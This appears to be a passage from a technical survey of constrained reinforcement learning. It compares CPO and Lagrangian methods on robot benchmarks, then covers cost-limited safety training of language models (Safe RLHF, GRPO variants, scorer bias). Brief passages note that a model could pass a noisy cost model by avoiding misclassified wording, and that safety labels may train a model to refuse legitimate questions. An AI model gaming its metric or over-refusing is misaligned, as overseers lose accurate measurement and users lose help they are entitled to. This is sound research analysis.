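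Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden disc. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC (the Lagrangian method that limits the tail of the cost distribution) both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, EMCC over the worst tenth of batches was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In a full-length episode, that is 10 unsafe steps in a row for CPO and 25 for WCSAC. The comparison probably understates the gap, because CPO's batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held one, and a maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher.

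CPO's final policies, however, had an average cost of 8.3, which was over the limit, while WCSAC's had an average cost of almost zero. TRPO-Lagrangian had an even lower EMCC than CPO, 0.19, because it had learned to cross the disc by the shortest route. Its cost was still 9 per episode. A low EMCC can therefore mean that the agent keeps its violations short, even if its total cost exceeds the limit.

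Dividing cost by episode length helps when episodes can end early. A hopping robot that soon falls over has little time to incur cost, so its total is low. Early in training on a hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, an off-policy method with a barrier near the limit, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher EMCC, at 0.85 against 0.76.

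### The Safety Gym results

The Safety Gym study of 2019 changed researchers' view of CPO more than any other study. Ray and colleagues combined three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), three tasks (reaching targets, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards to make 18 environments. They trained each algorithm three times in each environment, with a cost limit of 25.

To average results over such different tasks, they divided each one by the result for PPO, which ignored cost. An excess cost of 1 means the final policy was as far over the limit as PPO's, and 0 means it was within the limit.

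| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian removed 98% of the excess cost and kept a third of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO's higher return doesn't count in its favour.

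The averages combine very different results for different robots. With Point, the simplest, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of the excess cost. With the four-legged Doggo, CPO's excess cost was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's, and its return was only 0.552. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo's cost close to the limit by hardly doing the task, with returns of 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian and zero for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO and TRPO both learned to walk Doggo to the targets when they could ignore the hazards, so the robot itself wasn't the obstacle.

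### Why the 2017 and 2019 results disagree

In the 2017 CPO paper, CPO held cost closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method did. Ray and colleagues say that their results contradict this. Joshua Achiam was lead author of the first paper and joint lead author of the second. He later wrote that Safety Gym had revealed the limits of CPO and prompted a change of direction, which led to the PID Lagrangian method.

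The approximation errors that Ray and colleagues blame for CPO's violations can't be the full explanation, because TRPO-Lagrangian also relies on approximate gradients and a trust region, and it came close to the limit. The two methods probably differ in how they respond to an error that persists. If CPO always overestimates how much cost a step will remove, it calculates a new weight from the same wrong estimate at every update and removes too little cost each time. A Lagrangian weight keeps rising as long as the measured cost is over the limit, whatever the reason.

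The tasks were also harder. Safety Gym rearranges the hazards at the start of every episode, so the agent has to learn to avoid them wherever they are, whereas the boundary in the Circle task never moves. The poor results with Doggo fit this explanation, but CPO also exceeded the limit with Point, which is about as simple as the robots in the 2017 experiments.

A third difference is that Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping. This probably made CPO exceed its limit by more, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CPO without shaping exceeded its limit by far less in 2017 than it did on Safety Gym.

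Tuning may also have affected the results. Ray and colleagues adjusted the settings of each class of algorithm by hand, and warn that their results don't show the best that any class can do. The learning rate for the 2017 Lagrangian method was chosen from only two values, so the method may have been a weak baseline. Better tuning could explain why Lagrangian methods did well in 2019, but not why CPO did badly.

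Batches also held far fewer episodes in 2019 than in the 2017 point-agent experiments, which made the cost measurements noisier. Because all these factors changed at once, the results can't show how much each contributed. Task difficulty has the most direct support, because CPO's violations grew with the robot's complexity within a single study.

### Later tests that included CPO

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, reached a similar conclusion to Ray and colleagues. They built 72 test tasks for a range of robots, including arms, a drone and a humanoid, and set the target cost to zero. Every algorithm extended TRPO, so the differences came from how each one handled cost. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but gave up a lot of reward with complex robots. CPO and its projection-based variant kept their reward close to TRPO's but were less safe, again mostly with complex robots.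 CPO had particular trouble in a task where the robot chases several moving targets.

In other tests, CPO was safer than Lagrangian methods. In *SB-TRPO*, which also used a limit of zero, CPO had a larger share of cost-free episodes than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, though its return was negative on five of them. Eckel and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each, and CPO had the lower cost rate on all three. On PointCircle, CPO finished with a cost of 13, within the limit of 25, while TRPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 75 and a lower return.

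Results from 2026 are mixed too. Chemingui and colleagues found that CPO and Lagrangian methods both overshot their limits. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both generally met a limit of 25, but varied more around it than the paper's proposed off-policy method.

CPO has tended to overshoot the limit in several independent tests, but Lagrangian methods have not repeated the clear advantage they had in 2019. Which method does better seems to depend on the task, the limit and the implementation.

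Constrained learning with Doggo has also improved. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that its algorithm, CCPO, broke the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on DoggoGoal by the end of training. CCPO's return was close to the highest return among the methods it was compared with, which included CPO.

### CRAX and the value of more runs

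CRAX is a newer benchmark that runs entirely on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 environments. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, usually ten times per environment. They called a method safe in an environment if its final cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest return won that environment.

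| Method | Wins | Safe environments |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% |

CRPO switches between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost, and PPO-Sauté includes the remaining cost allowance in the agent's state. CRAX did not include CPO, so its results can't settle the argument about that method. As in Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but often earned little reward.

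The percentages make some small differences look important. Constrained methods aim for a cost of about 25, so many finish just above or below it. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3, and two of FOCOPS's four failures had costs of 25.1. One of those two was on the easiest version of Point Goal, where FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 but PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

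The final results also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training on the easiest level. P3O had the most wins, but of the four methods they compared, it also had the largest excess on every task except Point Circle. With the humanoid under a speed limit, its excess averaged more than the cost limit of 25, so its average cost was over 50. Milosevic and colleagues, by contrast, found that P3O had no cost regret on their version of that task. One possible reason is that CRAX starts the penalty weight at 0.01 and raises it by 10% at a time, which leaves the agent almost unrestrained at first.

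#### How many runs are enough

Training involves many random choices, such as the network's first parameters and the actions the agent tries, so two runs of the same method can end very differently. The *seed* is the number that fixes these choices, and researchers repeat training with several seeds to see how much the outcome varies. Tomilin and colleagues used up to 20 seeds on each of the eight easiest environments and calculated how far the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the average:

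| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds and an average return of 20, the interval would run from 12 to 28, so another method with an average of 25 might be no better. An interval can also be narrow by chance. On two tasks, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar returns. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

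Safety Gym used only three seeds per environment, too few for firm conclusions about any single environment. But the averages over all 18 environments rest on 54 runs per method, and the gap between average excesses of 0.593 and 0.018 is too large for chance alone to explain.

#### What fast simulation can and can't do

CRAX simulates about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and around a million with simpler robots. These speeds are 25 to 180 times the highest that Safety-Gymnasium reached on the same computer. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

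The speed makes it practical to repeat experiments and test more settings, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps needed for training. Each run used 500 million steps, 50 times the usual 10 million on Safety-Gymnasium. A real robot taking 20 actions a second would need more than nine months to complete that many.

The extra tests showed how much rankings depend on tuning. In the tuning runs on Point Push, FOCOPS earned a reward of about 50, while the two Lagrangian methods and P3O earned 25 to 34. Lowering PPO's clipping setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised those three to about 81, with almost no change in cost. The table of wins uses the original setting, so FOCOPS's lead on this task reflects the choice of settings as much as the methods.

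### Practical operations problems

Nearly all of these tests use simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead contains nine problems from industry, such as deciding which power stations to run, when to service compressors and how to blend fuels. Most have no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program can find the best possible reward with every constraint satisfied, which gives a reference point that robot benchmarks usually lack.

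CPO met the cost limit of 25 in four environments and TRPO-Lagrangian met it in five. Ramanujam and colleagues also scored every method under 101 different weightings of reward against safety, and identified the method that scored highest over the widest range of weightings. By this measure, TRPO-Lagrangian was the best in three environments and CPO in none. They add that CPO needs delicate tuning. However, they used the CPO routine from OmniSafe, whose documented version has the sign and scale errors described earlier, so some of CPO's poor results may come from the code.

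On fuel blending and two factory scheduling problems, no algorithm achieved a reward within 35% of the best possible while keeping the cost under 25. In scheduling, a slight change in an action can switch a machine to a different job and make the rest of the plan impossible. CPO's surrogates can handle costs that change abruptly, but when good and bad plans are so close together, even a small policy update can have a large effect, and the consequences often appear many time steps later.

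The cost is also harder to interpret here than in Safety Gym. In the scheduling problems, the simulator corrects impossible actions before carrying them out. Part of the cost is the size of these corrections, and the rest counts events such as a storage tank going over its capacity. A limit of 25 therefore doesn't translate simply into harm, and its meaning differs between problems.

### What to look for in a paper

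These details help a reader judge a claim that a method is safe:

- **The limit.** Compare it with the cost of an agent that ignores safety. On the easiest version of CRAX's Humanoid Height task, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 20, so meeting a limit of 25 there proves nothing.
- **The definition of cost.** Check which events count, whether later costs count for less, and whether the limit applies to the average episode or to nearly every episode.
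- **The starting policy.** Some methods begin with a policy that is already safe or already trained. Zhao and colleagues let two kinds of safety filter spend the first third of training without any constraint. The unsafe actions from such a phase belong in the total.
- **The number of steps.** A method that looks best after 500 million steps may not be the best after 10 million. If one method reuses old data, the fair comparison is in new environment steps, not in updates.
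- **The number of seeds.** Five is a reasonable minimum on most tasks, and the paper should show the spread between runs as well as the average.
- **Violations during training.** Look for the total cost as well as the excess over the limit, and for the worst episodes as well as the average one.
- **The tuning runs.** For P3O, the CRAX researchers tried 11 combinations of general settings with three seeds and 300 million steps each. That is 9.9 billion steps per task, about 20 times as many as one of the runs in the main results. On a real robot, every one of those trial runs would have had accidents of its own.

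## Training language models under a cost limit

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models on the same constrained problem, with helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost. An unsafe action here is a piece of text, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### How the problem carries over

The policy is the language model. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, but training methods often treat the whole response as one action, so an episode consists of a prompt and a single step. Other models then compute reward and cost scores using both the prompt and the response.

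In language model training, the state transitions are known, because each new state is the old text plus one token. But there are too many possible responses to calculate the model's average helpfulness or harm exactly, so a training algorithm has to estimate them by sampling and scoring responses. CPO's surrogates suit this setting.

Treating the whole response as one action removes the surrogate's usual error, which comes from using the states that the old policy visited. Here the states are prompts, which don't depend on the policy. However, the probability ratio for a whole response is the product of one ratio per token, so it can vary as much as the importance weights for a long episode. Algorithms therefore usually go back to one ratio per token and accept the approximation.

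### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains a language model to earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model for harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this formulation the standard one.

Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions raised agreement among workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

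The cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings. If workers ranked response $y$ as more harmful than $y'$, training raises the probability that the model gives to that ranking,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y)-C(y'))}}.$$

Rankings alone can't determine whether a response is within a cost limit, because adding 10 to every cost would leave all these probabilities unchanged. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

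Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrangian method to adjust the weight on cost.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds, each with new responses, new labels, and new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

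These figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the training data also improved from round to round. Dai and colleagues made a more direct comparison with fixed penalties, trying seven weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the Lagrangian method. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the Lagrangian method did.

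### What an average limit of zero allows

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses. The cost model gives 990 of them a cost of −1 and the other 10 a cost of +50. The average is

$$\frac{990\times(-1)+10\times50}{1{,}000}=-0.49,$$

so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in a hundred is severely harmful. At a million responses a day, that would be 10,000 severely harmful ones.

In the robot tasks, cost was never negative, so a limit of zero ruled out any unsafe step. Here each harmless response has a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one.

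*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model against a stricter limit than the original, then measures the model's cost on prompts not used in training. It releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the original limit. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. With 95% confidence, this puts the true failure rate below about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the researchers allowed.

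But the test still concerns the average. For the 1,000 responses above, the upper bound is about −0.28, so that model would pass too. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, and they may not once they rephrase requests to get round refusals. The researchers trained their cost model on rankings alone, so nothing in its training ties a score of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful.

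In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare a model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They report that their method produces less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. Their constraint adds up the percentiles at which cost has fallen and ignores those at which it has risen, so in principle a model could satisfy it even if its highest costs had risen.

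### Limiting how often harm occurs

A cost of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise turns the limit into a rate, which is easier to interpret. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used such costs with GRPO, a popular training method that needs no value network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage from its reward $R_i$ and the group's average:

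$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}.$$

The division can cancel the effect of a Lagrangian penalty. Suppose the reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\nu p$. Two responses have $p=0.2$ and $p=0.6$. With $\nu=0$ their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with $\nu=4$ they are 0 and −2. In both cases the advantages are +1 and −1, so raising the weight $\nu$ has no effect. When there are several costs, changing one weight can also alter the influence of the others.

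Girgis and colleagues solve this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path, with separate 1% limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving the wrong way. In real test scenes, the car stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% when the algorithm combined reward and costs before standardising. Neither figure reaches the required 99%. PPO-Lagrangian avoided more collisions and had a slightly better overall score in the harder, synthetic scenes.

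The costs in that study came from programmed rules. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) instead limited harm as judged by another model. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, with limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. The scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters, introduced a second problem. It ranked responses well but estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%.

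A Lagrangian weight stops changing when the scorer's average equals the limit $d$. If the scorer overstates the rate by $b$, the true rate settles at $d-b$. For refusals, that would be $0.10-0.16=-0.06$. A rate can't be negative, so the weight kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing. A scorer that understates harm has the opposite effect. When Han distorted another scorer's probabilities downwards, the penalty on harm fell to zero.

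To correct the scorer, Han fitted a curve that converts its scores into observed rates, using labelled responses from training. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 0.01. The algorithm used the corrected scores for the penalty and the limit, but kept the raw ones in the main reward, where their finer differences help to rank responses. The table shows the average harm rate over three training runs, on 1,037 test prompts designed to draw out harmful answers:

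| Training method | Does the weight affect the update? | Corrected scorer? | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a limit | – | – | 8.9% |
| Limit, standardised together | No | Yes | 10.2% |
| Limit, standardised separately | Yes | No | 7.6% |
| Limit, standardised separately | Yes | Yes | 4.8% |

The limit was useful only with both repairs. The rates are below 10% even without a limit because the limit applied to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty. On a set of image-based attacks not used in training, the harm rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

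A simple instruction to decline harmful requests did almost as well without any training, with 5.0% harm on the main test. But it made the model refuse 25% of harmless test questions, compared with 4% for the trained model.

A language model judged the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of a person who checked 200 of them. A stricter judge that could also see the images put one corrected model's harm rate at 12.6% instead of 7.1%. The rates were less reliable than the ranking of the methods, which is a weakness when the aim is to meet a numerical limit.

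### What replaces the trust region

These studies all use Lagrangian methods instead of solving CPO's constrained trust-region step. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this choice as typical in practice. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from an exact projection onto the set of safe distributions, but this is difficult to compute, so it uses Lagrangian weights inside GRPO instead. Other work avoids reinforcement learning. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

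The usual explanation is that language models are too large. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) says that TRPO's curvature calculations are too computationally demanding for them, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about CPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a vector with one entry per parameter takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the conjugate gradient method keeps about four such vectors in memory at once. This objection is weaker when training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, as Han's did.

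Two simpler devices do part of the trust region's work. PPO and GRPO clip the probability ratio of each token. Many methods also subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. On average, this penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. A trust region moves with the policy, so it limits each step but not the total distance travelled. The penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, where the quality of its writing tends to suffer, but it doesn't limit the size of any single step.

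Qi and colleagues argue that clipping suits language models badly because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. Clipping can block a change in a rare token's probability that hardly affects the model's behaviour, yet allow a much larger drop in the probability of a common token. Their alternative, DPPO, restricts updates according to how much probability has moved. Its simplest form uses only the change in the probability of the token that the model produced.

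One stability test trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should have approached a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common in this work. The main cause was the updates, at most 0.5% of the total, that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates was enough to prevent the collapse. In larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better results.

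*TROLL* (2025) enforces a KL limit at every token by moving the new distribution back inside the trust region. Neither method includes a cost limit, so these results don't show whether a better trust region would also keep harm closer to its limit.

### Cheaper exploration, dearer measurement

A robot that breaks its limit during training may already have hit someone, whereas a language model's harmful response can be scored and then deleted without any user seeing it. This makes it much easier to tolerate the violations that occur while a Lagrangian weight is still adjusting. Some harm remains, because people have to read some of these responses to label them. Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings for their crowdworkers to reduce the stress.

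Training a language model can also need far less new experience than training a Safety Gym robot, which takes 10 million steps. Han used 80 updates with 32 responses each, or 2,560 responses and fewer than a million tokens in total. But the language model had already learned to write from an enormous amount of text, and it gave harmful help on only 17% of the test prompts before this training began.

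The main difficulty is measuring harm. A simulator can record exactly when a robot enters a hazardous area, but in the final round of Safe RLHF the cost model classified only 86% of test responses correctly. If a cost model misclassified 14% of safe responses as harmful, a language model that never wrote anything harmful would still appear to have a harm rate of 14%, and would fail a limit of 10%. To pass, the language model would have to avoid wording that the cost model misclassifies as harmful, which wouldn't make it any safer.

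In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found this kind of error in Safe RLHF's cost model, which marked a response as unsafe for warning that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". They blame the model's sensitivity to keywords and the use of rankings, which force it to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. With five responses to a prompt, there are ten such comparisons but only five safety labels to correct them.

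This method's cost model learns from safety labels alone, and a fixed penalty on cost above the limit replaces the Lagrangian weight. Human judges preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons, but that figure reflects both changes, so it doesn't show which one helped. The labels mark any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a model trained on them may learn to refuse legitimate questions.

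Exploration is no longer low-risk when a language model acts on live systems. If an agent can send emails, delete files or make payments, its actions take effect before anyone can stop them, so learning from mistakes becomes as dangerous as it is for a robot. Developers can train the agent on a copy of the system instead, but the copy may be inaccurate, just as a robot simulator may be.

Designers can also block some actions in advance. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, lets the agent choose only from actions that its environment allows. This protects only against dangers that the designers have anticipated.

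SafeVLA, described in *Physical AI* (2026), applies constrained learning to models that control robots directly by turning images and instructions into movements. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), physical systems trained with Lagrangian methods often still need separate safeguards, both during training and after deployment.
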